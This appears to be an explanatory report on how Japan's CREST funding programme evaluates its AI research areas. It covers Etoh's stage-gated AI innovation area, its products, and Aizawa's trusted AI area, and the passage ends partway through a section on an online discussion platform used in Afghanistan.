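# How the AI research areas of Japan's CREST programme were evaluated, and what they produced

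## How CREST judges its research areas

CREST is a Japanese public programme, begun in 1995, that funds basic research by teams of scientists. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), which answers to the education and science ministry (MEXT), runs it alongside sister schemes such as PRESTO, for individual researchers, and ERATO, for large projects under one leader. MEXT's *戦略的創造研究推進事業について*, an overview of these schemes, puts JST's share of their draft budget for fiscal 2026 at 44.1 billion yen. Several CREST research areas deal with artificial intelligence (AI). In 2020, seven areas belonged to the AIP Network Lab, JST's part of a national project on AI, big data, the internet of things and cybersecurity.

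### From a government goal to a research team

CREST works from the top down. Each year MEXT sets strategic objectives, goals for research that the ministry expects to matter to science, society and the economy. Before choosing them, its officials study publication data, consult researchers and hold workshops with people from industry and the humanities. JST then designs research areas to serve each objective and appoints a research supervisor to head each area.

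JST's *第4回戦略的創造研究推進事業 国際レビュー 評価用資料* (2020), a briefing document for an international review of the programme, describes these steps for 2020, the year the trusted AI area began. Fifty-five JST staff held interviews with outside experts, 232 in total. MEXT gave formal notice of its objectives on 9 March, a standing committee of senior research directors assessed the proposed areas and supervisors on 27 March, and JST confirmed them on 13 April. At the time, JST had 86 research areas and 774 projects under way across all its schemes, serving 36 objectives.

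The supervisor has wide powers. A CREST supervisor usually picks 10 to 20 projects over several calls for proposals, and each team receives several hundred million yen, according to the appendix to the same document, JST's *第4回戦略的創造研究推進事業 国際レビュー 評価用資料（添付資料）* (2020). About ten area advisers read the proposals and help with the interviews. JST's board gives formal approval, but the supervisor decides which candidates reach the board and can later expand, redirect or stop a project.

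MEXT presents this discretion as a strength of the system. It cites Tadamitsu Kishimoto, who supervised an area on immune and infectious diseases and funded Shinya Yamanaka although some people thought the proposal belonged to another field. Yamanaka's work led to iPS cells and a Nobel Prize in 2012. Because supervisors have so much discretion, any evaluation of a research area largely assesses how well its supervisor did the job.

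### Who judges what

JST distinguishes project evaluations, which concern a single team, from area evaluations, which concern everything under one supervisor. Different people carry them out.

The supervisor and the area advisers judge the individual projects. They hold a mid-term evaluation about three years into any project planned to last five years or more, and an ex-post evaluation around the end. At mid-term they interview the team and consider its progress, prospects, organisation and spending. At the end they also consider the effects of the results on science, society and the economy.

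In October 2023 Akiko Aizawa, the supervisor of the trusted AI area, and twelve advisers assessed five teams in this way over three days. JST's *研究領域「信頼されるAIシステムを支える基盤技術」中間評価（課題評価）結果* gives a short comment on each team but no grades, and lists "none" under external evaluators. The only judges were therefore the supervisor who had picked the teams and the advisers who guide them. Outsiders can take part, as a brain scientist did in the mid-term evaluation of the symbiotic interaction area's teams chosen in 2018.

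JST appoints outside experts to evaluate each area, four to six per area under the procedure it described in 2020. Under the conflict-of-interest provisions in its *戦略的創造研究推進事業(先端的低炭素化技術開発及び先端的カーボンニュートラル技術開発(ALCA-Next)を除く。)の実施に関する規則（抜粋）* (2023), JST excludes relatives of the person under evaluation, colleagues in the same department or company, close collaborators, people with a close teacher–student or direct employment tie, and direct competitors. It can also exclude anyone else it considers an interested party.

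The panel holds its mid-term evaluation three to four years after research starts, provided the area has projects planned to last at least five years. The ex-post evaluation comes shortly before or after the area closes. Each time, the supervisor submits a written report, which the experts read before interviewing the supervisor. Aizawa's report, JST's *研究領域「信頼されるAIシステムを支える基盤技術」研究領域中間評価用資料* (2025), starts with the strategic objective, the projects and their funding, then covers the supervisor's aims, the selection of projects, the choice of advisers and the management of the area. Kenji Mase's slides for the final evaluation of the symbiotic interaction area, *人間と情報環境の共生インタラクション基盤技術の創出と展開* (2025), cover much the same headings and add the progress of the projects.

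The panel has two questions to answer:

1. How well has the supervisor managed the area?
2. How far has the area come towards its strategic objective or, at the end, has it achieved it? Panels consider scientific and technical contributions here, and social and economic ones.

Under JST's *戦略的創造研究推進事業(新技術シーズ創出)の実施に関する規則（領域評価関係 抜粋）* (2024), the body that carries out a mid-term evaluation sets the more specific criteria, and those under evaluation are told the result and can comment. JST publishes the panel's report and the supervisor's report on its website. In 2020, the procedure also included an ungraded follow-up, done on paper about five years after an area ended. JST was then proposing to drop this follow-up for individual areas.

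JST acknowledged in 2020 that its panels did not assess whether MEXT had set a sensible objective, or whether the research area was a sensible way to pursue it. An area can therefore earn a high grade for pursuing its objective well, even if the objective was badly chosen. There was also no procedure for passing a panel's advice back to MEXT.

### How far the panel depends on the supervisor

The panel members are outsiders, but much of their material comes from inside the area. Under JST's 2024 rule, they judge an area at mid-term from the supervisor's account of the project evaluations "and so on". The supervisor and advisers wrote those evaluations, so the evidence includes their opinion of their own teams.

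JST's list of indicators also includes citation rates, shares of highly cited papers, international comparisons, patents, licences and start-ups. But in its 2020 comparison with foreign funding agencies, JST said it made limited use of such data because its criteria focus on results that appear while an area is still running. It also reported that experts struggle to survey a whole area when the research crosses disciplines, and that success is hard to define in numbers when an area begins.

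Paper and patent counts are easy to check in public databases, so there is little reason to doubt them. But a handful of experts working from a report and an interview can hardly establish what the supervisor left out, such as a stalled project, or how a similar group would have done without CREST money. The final panel reports on the AI-related areas give totals of papers and patent applications but no comparison group.

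### What "excellent" means on the scale

In 2020 JST's panels used four grades: particularly excellent (特に優れている, A+), excellent (優れている, A), ordinary (普通, B) and not good (良くない, C). JST wrote that no area had received a B or C in recent years, so "excellent" was in practice the lowest grade given. It also wrote that its evaluators tended to be lenient out of support for the area.

CREST's grade names are vague, but JST once published fuller definitions for its sister scheme ERATO. According to JST's *評価基準*, the criteria for ERATO evaluations in 2004, the overall grades meant:

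| Grade | Results that serve the strategic objective |
|---|---|
| A+ | The project obtained sufficient results |
| A | The project obtained results |
| B | The results were somewhat insufficient |
| C | The results were markedly insufficient |

These definitions suggest that an A in this family of schemes was closer to a passing grade than the English word "excellent" implies, though CREST panels did not have to follow them.

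In October 2020, JST proposed replacing the separate panel for each area with panels of eight to ten members, each covering a broad field such as information technology. These panels would also judge whether an area had been worth setting up. JST also considered reducing the scale to two grades, based on whether an area had produced results that served its strategic objective.

The reports changed soon afterwards. The fiscal 2018 mid-term report on intelligent information processing had a general opinion, a separate verdict on each question and an overall grade. The fiscal 2021 CREST reports on that area and on symbiotic interaction each end with a single sentence about the area's contribution to the objective, much like the two-grade test JST had in mind. By fiscal 2023 the reports were using graded language again, with the phrase "highly excellent" (非常に優れていた), which is not on the 2020 scale.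 It sounds like the top grade and probably is, but the 2024 rule's article on mid-term evaluations has no list of grades to confirm this.

### The verdicts on the AI-related areas

The area on intelligent information processing started in 2014 and selected 11 projects on systems that cooperate with people, including household robots and aids for the social interaction of autistic children. Its supervisor, Norihiro Hagita, reported to the final panel in JST's *研究領域「人間と調和した創造的協働を実現する知的情報処理システムの構築」研究領域事後評価用資料* (2022). Hagita broke the strategic objective into 15 check items, ranging from dialogue that fits the situation to ethical and legal issues, and used them to run the area. The midterm panel praised the check items in JST's *CREST｢人間と調和した創造的協働を実現する知的情報処理システムの構築｣研究領域中間評価報告書* (fiscal 2018), so the supervisor had in effect supplied some of the criteria for judging his own area. The panel rated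 the management particularly excellent and the area overall excellent, although it could not yet tell which core technologies the teams needed to master.

The final evaluation came three years later. In JST's *CREST｢人間と調和した創造的協働を実現する知的情報処理システムの構築｣研究領域事後評価報告書*, the panel counted 974 international papers, 49 domestic patent applications and 5 foreign ones. It concluded that the area had "contributed sufficiently" to results that serve the objective. However, there was little research on natural-language dialogue, and the area had still not shown a general method for bringing such systems into everyday use, which the mid-term panel had hoped to see.

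The symbiotic interaction area, which Mase supervised from 2017 to 2024, funded 16 projects on how people interact with networked devices, robots and each other. Its mid-term panel was the most critical of any AI-related area's. The panel wrote in JST's fiscal 2021 report, *CREST｢人間と情報環境の共生インタラクション基盤技術の創出と展開｣研究領域中間評価報告書*, that the area's results were not yet sufficient for the strategic objective and that it was hard to see what kind of society the research was meant to serve. It asked Mase to redefine the area's central idea, the "foundation technology" that supports interaction. It nonetheless concluded that the area could be expected to contribute.

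Mase acted on at least part of this. The area developed a shared framework called "Social-ware", which links technologies to the design of society, and set up a task force to work with cognitive scientists, social scientists and brain researchers. The final panel called the framework a major result and rated the area highly excellent in JST's *CREST｢人間と情報環境の共生インタラクション基盤技術の創出と展開｣研究領域事後評価報告書* (fiscal 2024). It counted 1,372 international papers and 56 patent applications. It also listed uses outside the laboratory, including clearer announcements for the Tokaido Shinkansen railway and a mixed-reality system that surgeons had used in 67 brain operations. Its main regret about the selection was that it included few mechanical engineering projects.

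An earlier area on human-centred information technology had met its goals "at a particularly high level", according to JST's *CREST｢共生社会に向けた人間調和型情報技術の構築｣研究領域事後評価報告書*. The AI innovation area had both a mid-term evaluation (JST's *CREST｢イノベーション創発に資する人工知能基盤技術の創出と統合化｣研究領域中間評価報告書*) and a final one (*CREST｢イノベーション創発に資する人工知能基盤技術の創出と統合化｣研究領域事後評価報告書*). Mid-term evaluations have also been done for the trusted AI area (JST's *CREST｢信頼されるAIシステムを支える基盤技術｣研究領域中間評価報告書*) and for an area that joins mathematics with information science (*CREST｢数学・数理科学と情報科学の連携・融合による情報活用基盤の創出と社会課題解決に向けた展開｣研究領域中間評価報告書*).

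The table lists these judgements by Japanese fiscal year, which runs from April to March. Entries that begin "on science" or "on management" cover only that question.

| Fiscal year | Research area | Evaluation | Panel's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Human-centred information technology | Ex-post | Goals met at a particularly high level |
| 2018 | Intelligent information processing | Mid-term | Excellent |
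| 2020 | AI innovation area | Mid-term | On science: great impact can be expected |
| 2021 | Intelligent information processing | Ex-post | Contributed sufficiently |
| 2021 | Symbiotic interaction | Mid-term | Can be expected to contribute |
| 2023 | Mathematics and information science | Mid-term | On management: selection of projects largely appropriate |
| 2023 | AI innovation area | Ex-post | Highly excellent |
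| 2024 | Symbiotic interaction | Ex-post | Highly excellent |
| 2024 | Trusted AI area | Mid-term | On management: approach very meaningful |

The scale separates these areas poorly because every judgement is favourable and the wording changes so often that a reader cannot rank an area from 2021 against one from 2023. Even within a single year, the wording may reveal little about the individual area. The closing verdict in JST's *さきがけ｢新しい社会システムデザインに向けた情報基盤技術の創出｣研究領域事後評価報告書*, a report on a PRESTO area, looks like a standard sentence, since it is word for word the one that the intelligent information processing area received in fiscal 2021.

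Small differences in wording might still matter. In the old ERATO definitions, only the word "sufficient" separated an A+ from an A. If the 2021 panels followed a similar convention, "contributed sufficiently" was a top mark and "can be expected to contribute" was one grade lower, which would fit the critical tone of the symbiotic interaction report. This is a guess, because the table has only one mid-term verdict from that year. Three years later, the symbiotic interaction area had the same grade as the AI innovation area, so readers couldn't tell from the final verdicts alone that its mid-term evaluation had been so difficult.

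In their comments, which are more informative than the grades, the panels often found some kind of expertise missing among the advisers. The AI innovation area needed specialists in ethical, legal and social issues, and the trusted AI area needed people who knew quality assurance for machine learning, research ethics or causal inference. The panel on mathematics and information science wanted physicists and tougher discussion, and the final panel on symbiotic interaction would have liked people from policy, medicine and business. These gaps affect more than the advice a team receives, because the advisers also judge the projects and the outside panel relies on those judgements.

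## The AI innovation area, 2016–2024

Minoru Etoh, a professor at Osaka University, ran the AI innovation area much as a venture-capital firm runs a fund. The strategic objective called for ways to combine fast-changing AI techniques so that society could use large and varied data. In his final report to JST, dated January 2024, Etoh argued that Japan's weakness in AI was a lack of skill at building working systems with a business in mind. American and Chinese technology companies were far ahead in this, so he looked for problems in Japanese society and industry that a few dozen researchers and engineers could solve.

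### Choosing projects like an investor

Etoh accepted two kinds of proposal: systems that solved a particular social or industrial problem, submitted with a business model, and general techniques, such as video recognition, that many applications would need. He turned down anything in between. Teams proposing systems also faced a checklist: whether a reader could picture what 300 million yen would produce, whether the team had data or a plan to get it, and whether people would still use the result in 10 or 20 years. Etoh wanted small problems with useful solutions. In slides for the mid-term panel, which JST published, he gave "build a self-driving car" as an example of a problem that was too big.

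The scoring was unusual for a public funder. Etoh ignored average scores and looked for proposals that divided the reviewers, ideally seven in favour and three against. He took some that three or more reviewers, himself included, had rejected on paper. Averaging favours proposals that nobody objects to, but a split vote may mean that some reviewers have seen a large opportunity. Etoh also gave extra credit for risk, reasoning that "a project that cannot fail always fails". His advisers included a start-up investor, the head of an AI business and a design specialist from Hitachi, and he wrote that he could not have chosen the split proposals without them.

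The area received 140 applications between 2016 and 2018, and Etoh selected 18. Each team could receive up to 75 million yen for a first phase of about two and a half years. Teams that passed a stage gate could then receive up to 300 million yen for three more years.

The caps were loose, because Etoh could top up a project that needed a prototype, a larger experiment or better data. He did so 14 times in the first phase and 10 times in the second. The first-phase teams spent 1,582.7 million yen in total, or about 88 million each, and the 11 second-phase teams spent 3,181.0 million. Four of those 11 planned on only about 250 million yen each. Etoh said this was because their leaders had been associate professors when he selected them and could not assemble large groups.

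Each second-phase team also agreed with Etoh on a vision statement, a short text describing the world it wanted to bring about. He judged progress against this statement and gave papers little weight. Some statements were easier to check than others. Koichi Shinoda's team promised deep learning 100,000 times faster than before, and Goichiro Hanaoka's promised privacy-preserving analysis for any kind of data processing by 2028, four years after the area ended. Yoichi Ochiai's team, which works on technology for disabled people, promised to sustain a "cultural movement", and it is unclear what would count as failure.

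### What happened at the gate

Etoh published the gate criteria in September 2018 and warned the teams that about half would pass. Beyond meeting the first-phase goals, teams needed a clear route to innovation, a single problem for the whole group to work on, and a reason why they needed more money from CREST in particular.

Four teams responded by pairing up. Etoh had told them beforehand that mergers would not help and that they should recruit new outsiders instead, and the advisers disagreed over whether to allow it. He let both mergers through after the applicants confirmed that each new team would work on one clearly defined problem. Seven of the 18 original teams therefore did not lead a second-phase project:

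| Leader | Subject | First-phase spending (million yen) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taishiro Kishimoto | Language processing for mental illness | 90.0 | Joined Shin'ichi Satoh's media-analysis team |
| Shiho Moriai | Privacy-preserving data mining | 81.0 | Joined Hanaoka's team |
| Ryuji Hamamoto | Cancer diagnosis and treatment | 136.8 | Left CREST for other funding |
| Takenao Ohkawa | Managing grazing cattle | 114.8 | Ended |
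| Yuji Sekiya | Detecting cyberattacks | 85.9 | Ended |
| Katsufumi Sato | Ocean data from sea animals | 85.3 | Ended |
| Tokuyasu Kakuta | Drafting legal documents | 64.7 | Ended |

The gate was milder than Etoh had warned, since 13 of the 18 groups carried on in some form. The five that left had cost 487.5 million yen, about a tenth of the area's total spending, but they also produced results. For example, Sato's team fitted sensors to sea turtles and showed that temperatures from the turtles' deep dives improved ocean forecasts several months ahead, as Etoh reported to JST in 2021.

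The best-known system from Hamamoto's team at the National Cancer Center looks for tumours and precancerous growths during a colonoscopy. According to slides by the centre's endoscopist Masayoshi Yamada (2021), the software analyses 30 video frames a second, estimates whether there is a lesion and where, and circles it on the screen within about 0.3 seconds. In 2017 Etoh gave the team an extra 10 million yen for this work. At the gate he decided that the electronics company NEC could continue the endoscopy work without CREST, while the team's research on other cancers moved to a separate government programme called PRISM.

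Japan approved the software as a medical device on 30 November 2020, and NEC put it on sale in January 2021 as WISE VISION Endoscopy (NEC, 2021). It was one of several such products. Chugai Igakusha, a medical publisher, lists an AI system for colonoscopy approved in Japan in 2018 and four others approved in 2020. Hamamoto reported in March 2026 that a successor to NEC's software had been approved in March 2025 and was in clinical use. The successor helps doctors tell types of growth apart.

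CREST was only partly responsible for the system. Yamada's timeline for it starts in fiscal 2015, a year before the area began, and other public programmes also supported the group. Still, the system is the area's clearest case of research reaching patients, and it came from a team that did not continue past the gate. Leaving at the gate was therefore not a reliable sign that a project had failed, which supports Etoh's account of the gate's purpose.

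### The complaints of 2021 and Etoh's answers

The mid-term panel rated the area excellent, in practice the lowest grade at the time. It praised the firm selection and Etoh's help in introducing teams to companies. But the panel, whose report JST published, also had several complaints:

- There were few patent applications.
- Projects had weak links with one another, especially those on basic AI techniques with those on applications.
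- Nobody had a numerical measure of how far a team had come towards its vision statement.
- Basic research was thinly represented, and few women led teams.

The panel's complaint about patents relies on a doubtful count. The panel wrote that five teams had filed 10 applications. Etoh's report, which it was assessing, listed 22 domestic and 7 international applications for the whole area by November 2020, about three times as many. His slides credit exactly five of the second-phase teams with patents, but give them 23 in total. The panel may have counted on some narrower basis.

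Etoh dealt with the lack of measures most directly. During 17 site visits in the second phase, he set milestones with the teams, such as numbers of users, client companies or predictive accuracy, and asked them to announce each milestone publicly. This gave the teams definite targets, but public announcements are a weak test of success because the teams and their institutions write them. Of the 13 second-phase announcements in Etoh's final report, five are exhibits at technology fairs.

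Etoh did less about the links between projects. Apart from joint events for CREST's AI-related areas, he left collaboration to the teams, and he asked the final panel to consider that each team already mixed engineers with doctors, fishery scientists or companies. The mid-term panel had also wanted the advisers to take part more. Etoh added online meetings, but admitted that he had picked advisers so senior and busy that he could not press them to attend.

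### The verdict of 2024

The final panel rated the area highly excellent and called Etoh's methods a possible role model. In the report JST published, it counted 575 international and 25 domestic papers from the second phase alone, although Etoh had not made papers a priority. It also counted 12 patent applications, half of them international, and 11 releases of software or databases. Twelve applications from 11 teams fell short of the growth the mid-term panel had hoped for, but the final panel did not return to the earlier complaint.

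Two of the achievements in the panel's report fit poorly with other documents. One is deep learning "100,000 times faster" from Shinoda's team. In Etoh's final report, that number appears as the team's vision. The results he describes are an algorithm that can train a model across about 100,000 nodes of the Fugaku supercomputer, a mathematical proof about how quickly a training method converges, and image recognition on special hardware. At mid-term, the hardware ran 100 times faster than an ordinary processor and 10 times faster than a graphics chip. The panel may have seen a measurement elsewhere, but it seems to have mistaken the goal for a result.

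The panel presented a list of start-ups as a product of the area, but one of them, the security company ZenmuTech, was founded in March 2014, more than two years before the area began. Better examples on the list are Ocean Eyes (2019), Tokyo Artisan Intelligence (2020), which puts AI on small devices, and Sigron (2022), which offers remote diagnosis from brain-wave recordings.

The panel did not judge whether the area had led to innovation. It wrote that innovation cannot be produced to order and left that judgment to future evaluations.

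### From technique to product

Nearly three years on, some of that evidence has come in. Four of the second-phase results show how different the routes were.

**QueryAhead.** Hanaoka's team worked on secure computation, which lets organisations analyse data together without showing it to one another. The principle is well known, but the calculations are slow. One bottleneck was shuffling, in which two parties put hidden records into a random order that neither knows. The team prepared special sets of random numbers in advance, which minimised communication during the shuffle and made shuffling more than 100 times faster than with earlier two-party methods. Sorting and joining database tables also became faster. The method is at the core of QueryAhead, a tool the team developed with ZenmuTech for people without training in cryptography.

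ZenmuTech joined the Tokyo Stock Exchange's Growth Market in March 2025, according to Envalith's company profile, *ZenmuTech, Inc*. Most of its income comes from a product that protects data on office computers, rather than from QueryAhead. ZenmuTech's *2026年12月期 第2四半期 決算説明資料* (2026), which covers the first half of 2026, reported QueryAhead sales of 29 million yen, or 9.5% of the company's total. QueryAhead sales fell 67% from a year earlier because one-off work on projects such as government-led research had ended. Their share of total sales was 19% in 2024, according to ZenmuTech (2025).

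More than 80% of QueryAhead's revenue comes from labour-intensive contracts, mostly for government projects, so the product still depends heavily on public money. ZenmuTech plans to turn it into a cloud subscription at the end of 2026. QueryAhead has brought secure computation closer to practical use, as Etoh said, but ZenmuTech has yet to show that there is a steady market for it.

**On-device learning chips.** Most AI chips in machines only apply a model trained elsewhere. Hiroki Matsutani's team at Keio University wanted cheap chips that keep learning where they are installed, because a motor's normal vibration, for example, differs from one factory to the next. The team used a small three-layer neural network that learns to reproduce normal sensor readings, taking them one at a time and gradually forgetting old ones. When the network reproduces a new reading badly, the machine may be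 about to fail.

The chipmaker ROHM, which had a group in Matsutani's team, built a prototype chip based on his algorithm, as Power Systems Design reported. In 2024 the final panel still described the chip as a planned product. Benson (2025), in *Rohm Breaks Ground With First Self-Contained, AI-Equipped MCU*, reported the launch of ROHM microcontrollers that can learn and detect faults without a server. ROHM's product page, *Edge Computing AI MCUs (Solist-AI™ MCUs)*, describes the same three-layer design. Of the four results, this one has the shortest path from a CREST paper to a product that factories can buy.

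**RaptGen.** Michiaki Hamada's team at Waseda University designs aptamers, short strands of RNA or similar molecules that fold into shapes and attach to a chosen target, such as a protein. Laboratories usually find them by searching huge pools of random sequences. The team first built RaptRanker, software that picks the most promising sequences from such an experiment, and then RaptGen, a generative model that proposes new ones. Another model, RfamGen, helps design artificial RNA with a chosen structure and function. The drug company Ribomic was using a prototype of the team's system by early 2021, and the team later produced aptamers against the dengue virus and the virus that causes COVID-19. So far, the team's main products are research tools and papers. Etoh put the time needed to develop a drug at ten years, so the lack of a medicine in 2026 would be little evidence of failure.

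**Ocean Eyes.** Satellites measure sea surface temperature, which helps fishers find fish, but clouds block much of their view. Masaaki Iiyama's team trained a neural network to fill in the missing parts of the images. The team also built a model that predicted good bonito fishing grounds better than the average fisher could. Members of the team founded Ocean Eyes in April 2019 to sell forecasts. The resulting service gives boats cloud-free temperature maps and ocean forecasts through a web browser, according to *漁海況情報サービス 『漁場ナビPro』*, a page from Japan's space agency, JAXA.

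In May 2026 the company signed an agreement on a smart-fishing project in Mauritius, according to Washinmura's *OceanEyes Launches Smart Fishing Project in Mauritius* (2026). It has also adapted its fishing model to predict where whales will appear, so that boats can avoid them. The technique works, but the company still has to create demand for it. Yuusuke Tanaka, who works there, wrote in *Toward a More Predictable Ocean*, a 2026 conference abstract, that people have made little use of ocean forecasts so far, partly because customers do not know what to do with raw figures for currents and temperature.

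### The area and large language models

Etoh's harshest criticism, written in 2024, was that the area had not responded to the advances that led to today's large language models. When the area began in 2016, the leading form of deep learning was the convolutional network, which is mainly good at images. Researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind large language models, in 2017. Shinoda's team had set out to speed up convolutional networks and did not test transformers on Fugaku until 2022.

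Part of the problem was that nobody proposed basic research on language processing, speech or sound, so Etoh had none to choose from. Some applied projects used language processing, including Kishimoto's on mental illness and Kakuta's on legal documents, but neither set out to improve the underlying technology.

Etoh had worked on machine translation himself, so he almost certainly knew what was happening. In February 2021 he told the mid-term panel that transformers had radically changed translation and that AI research plans made three years earlier had become useless. He concluded that projects should commit to a social problem, because problems change more slowly than techniques. By 2024 he thought that this focus on fixed goals had kept the area from following the technology.

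Two views emerged when Etoh and his advisers discussed this before the final evaluation. One was that AI is a catalyst for other fields, and that by starting from problems in hospitals, fisheries and factories, the teams could do useful work without being disrupted by each new technique. The other was that AI is itself the foundation that a country must build, and that the area should have had a plan for changing direction once generative AI became dominant.

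Etoh partly agreed with both. He thought that the area had shown what Japanese teams could do with AI as a catalyst, but that work on the foundations would need a larger organisation with stronger direction from the top. Ideally, he wrote, the managers would have kept the social goals and quickly replaced the technology used to pursue them.

The first view is convincing for most of the individual projects. For example, a sensor that learns the normal sound of a motor does not need a large language model. The view is less convincing for the area as a whole, because the area's name included "fundamental AI technologies" and its strategic objective referred to their rapid advance. The area's budget was also flexible enough to pay for at least one new project on transformers after 2021.

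The final panel largely took the first view. It praised Etoh for keeping the research steady amid rapid technical change and did not mention language models. It also concluded that the area's results in creating fundamental AI technologies were very large, although Etoh himself had judged that part of the work inadequate.

### Was the stage gate worth it?

Etoh defended the gate mainly because it let him take chances on people. By his count, seven of the project leaders were associate professors when he chose them, and he could not have accepted most proposals from researchers at that level if each had required full funding from the start. The prospect of losing their funding also made the leaders think seriously about how others would use their research.

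The drawbacks mostly affected the teams. Good researchers on fixed-term contracts want about five years of security, which a project that may stop after two and a half years cannot offer. Etoh also said that leaders who were not used to having a project cut short were disappointed, and that this strained their relations with their evaluators. Teams may also reshape their research to get through the gate, as the two mergers suggest. The final panel agreed that the system did not always suit universities and asked JST to compare the area with others over the long term.

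In 2024 Etoh suggested keeping the unsuccessful teams in CREST instead of ending their projects, which would answer the objection about job security while still directing most of the money to the strongest proposals. He also suggested a ten-year fund that would invest in each project in stages, whenever it was ready, with no common deadline. He wrote that new businesses in information technology take five years on average, so a five-year programme ends just as its results become visible. He asked people to judge his own experiment by whether its project leaders had grown after ten years.

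## The trusted AI area since 2020

Akiko Aizawa, a professor at the National Institute of Informatics, runs the trusted AI area without a stage gate. She expected teams to have trouble hiring researchers, partly because of the conditions they could offer, so she gave each team a budget for its whole project. In return, applicants had to commit to milestones for the mid-term evaluation. They also had to define trust in AI and explain how they would measure it. Aizawa's 2025 report to JST shows that many of the area's later difficulties concerned this definition.

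### Twelve projects

Aizawa received 128 applications between 2020 and 2022, interviewed 31 teams and accepted 12. Their planned funding comes to 3,729 million yen:

| Leader | Subject | Chosen | Planned funding (million yen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takayuki Ito | Online discussion with AI agents | 2020 | 387 |
| Kentaro Inui | AI that explains its judgements in language | 2020 | 304 |
| Isao Echizen | Countering fake media | 2020 | 321 |
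| Masataka Goto | Music recommendations that users can explore | 2020 | 307 |
| Kensaku Mori | Medical robots that express uncertainty | 2020 | 302 |
| Hisashi Kashima | Problem-solving by people and AI together | 2021 | 288 |
| Shinya Takamaeda | Machine learning spread over many devices | 2021 | 310 |
| Ichiro Takeuchi | Statistical tests for AI findings | 2021 | 307 |
| Seiji Yamada | Helping people trust AI to the right degree | 2021 | 308 |
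| Atsushi Shimada | Analysing how students learn | 2022 | 298 |
| Shohei Shimizu | Finding causes in data | 2022 | 296 |
| Mahito Sugiyama | Joining machine learning to symbolic logic | 2022 | 298 |

The cap was 300 million yen per team, excluding overheads. Aizawa kept only 15.92 million yen in reserve, so she had to apply to JST to give a team more. JST approved increases of 111.2 million yen over four years.

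In her report, Aizawa sorted the teams into four groups of three: social problems, cooperation between people and AI, the principles of AI, and foundations for other systems. In its mid-term report, which JST published, the outside panel praised her for choosing a balanced set of projects across these groups. However, she seems to have defined the groups after choosing the teams, so the even split is weak evidence of balance, and the variety of subjects is better evidence.

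ChatGPT appeared two years after the area began. Aizawa asked the teams to check their plans every year against the latest developments in AI, and several revised them. Inui's team began to study the internal workings of large language models, and Kashima's team used language models as the AI partner in its research on cooperation. The panel praised these changes and asked for more. Etoh thought his own area had lacked this flexibility, though Aizawa had an easier task because Inui's team already specialised in language.

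### Trust as quality, trust as a judgement

Takamaeda's team approached trust through engineering, where a system can be made more accurate or secure without asking whether anyone trusts it. The team defined trust as four properties of a system: it protects privacy as intended, benefits its honest users fairly, adapts to changing conditions and uses little energy.

Yamada's team models how people come to trust an AI too much or too little, and designs cues that prompt them to correct this. The team has built a prototype for reading chest X-rays that is meant to detect when a doctor's trust in the AI is too high or too low.

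Yamada's approach is closer to the area's stated aim, which puts "the human who trusts AI" at the centre of the research. People can trust a bad system or distrust a good one, so improving a system may not change their trust in it, and greater trust may be harmful if the system does not deserve it. A team that measures only accuracy will miss both problems.

In November 2023 the advisers told Aizawa that some project teams had not shown what they meant by trusted AI, although she had required a definition for selection. They wanted an account of what the area as a whole would deliver. They also saw weak links between teams and within some teams, and noticed that young researchers asked few questions.

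A month earlier, Aizawa and the advisers had found a similar gap when they evaluated the five projects chosen in 2020. According to their comments, published by JST, Ito's team needed an objective way to judge whether a group had reached a "better" agreement. Mori's team needed to work out how expressing uncertainty would lead doctors to trust a surgical robot, and how to measure this.

In response, Aizawa held two sessions in 2024 at which project leaders and advisers discussed their definitions in mixed groups. The first session was confused because some teams talked only about the AI's performance. To resolve this, Aizawa used a model from a seminar by Fukushima, a fellow at JST's research strategy centre. The model separates the "trustor", a person, from the "trustee", the AI. Trustworthiness is a quality of the AI that data can support, while trust is the person's judgement, which can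 exist without evidence. Aizawa also replaced the leaders' one-way progress talks with poster sessions.

Aizawa reported that teams which had aimed only at quality assurance were starting to put trustworthiness at the centre of their work. But under the model, trustworthiness is also a kind of quality, so it is unclear how far these teams had moved towards studying people. She also argued that performance sometimes largely determines whether people trust systems that serve as social infrastructure. This is a reasonable defence of Takamaeda's approach, although research with users is still needed to show that better performance increases trust.

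The outside panel credited Aizawa with giving firm direction on a difficult concept. It also found that some in the area still assumed that better quality would be enough for people to trust AI.

### The mid-term verdict

In early 2025 the panel rated the area "excellent", a weaker term than the "highly excellent" the AI innovation area received when it ended a year earlier. The panel counted 530 international and 46 domestic papers, 128 awards and six patent applications, two of them international. Nearly every team had published software or data.

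A few teams account for much of the area's output and media coverage. Aizawa credited Echizen's team with 172 reviewed papers, about 30% of the area's total. The panel counted 456 media reports and press releases for the area. It credited Echizen's team with 204 media reports and Goto's with 228, which leaves 24 for the other ten teams if the panel counted the same way throughout.

Twelve teams filed only six patent applications, half as many as 11 teams filed in the second phase of the AI innovation area. The panel did not object. Some of the teams prefer to give their work away. Takamaeda's team, for example, releases its software as open source at an early stage.

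The panel mainly criticised the management for too little cooperation between the teams. It accepted that the pandemic had made this harder, but noted that Aizawa still held site visits online. It liked the 12 seminars at which teams introduced their fields to one another. Aizawa's report has no clear example of a result that two teams produced together.

The panel wanted more expert advice in fields including causal inference, the subject of Shimizu's entire project, although Aizawa had written that every project had an adviser who worked on a related topic. The panel also thought that sociologists, company researchers and policy practitioners who try to change society through technology would be helpful.

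The panel also worried about how the public would understand the area's name, "Trusted AI", which attracts attention and can influence government policy. The panel therefore asked the researchers to state what they mean by trust, the conditions under which their technology works, how much it can guarantee and what users should watch out for.

The area was more successful at holding workshops with foreign researchers than at finding foreign partners. The panel praised its meetings with European researchers, which took place every year from 2021 to 2024. But Aizawa accepted none of the eight Franco-Japanese proposals submitted in 2021 and 2022. In June 2023 she began to look for partners through the US National Science Foundation, and two researchers attended an event at Carnegie Mellon University the following year. She concluded that a suitable match would be hard to find, and turned to CIFAR,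 a Canadian research organisation considering cooperation with JST.

The projects chosen in 2020 were due to end in March 2026, the date that JST's *Social information technologies to counter infodemics* gives for Echizen's project. Their final evaluations do not appear to be public yet, so the official judgements of the results below date from 2023 and 2025.

### A discussion platform in Afghanistan

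Ito's team puts AI agents into online discussions to encourage people to contribute and help the group reach agreement. In August 2021, as American troops left Kabul, the team and a partner company kept the platform running so that Afghans could describe their problems and criticise the situation. The team hid users' names for their safety and passed information to UN-Habitat, the United Nations agency for human settlements.

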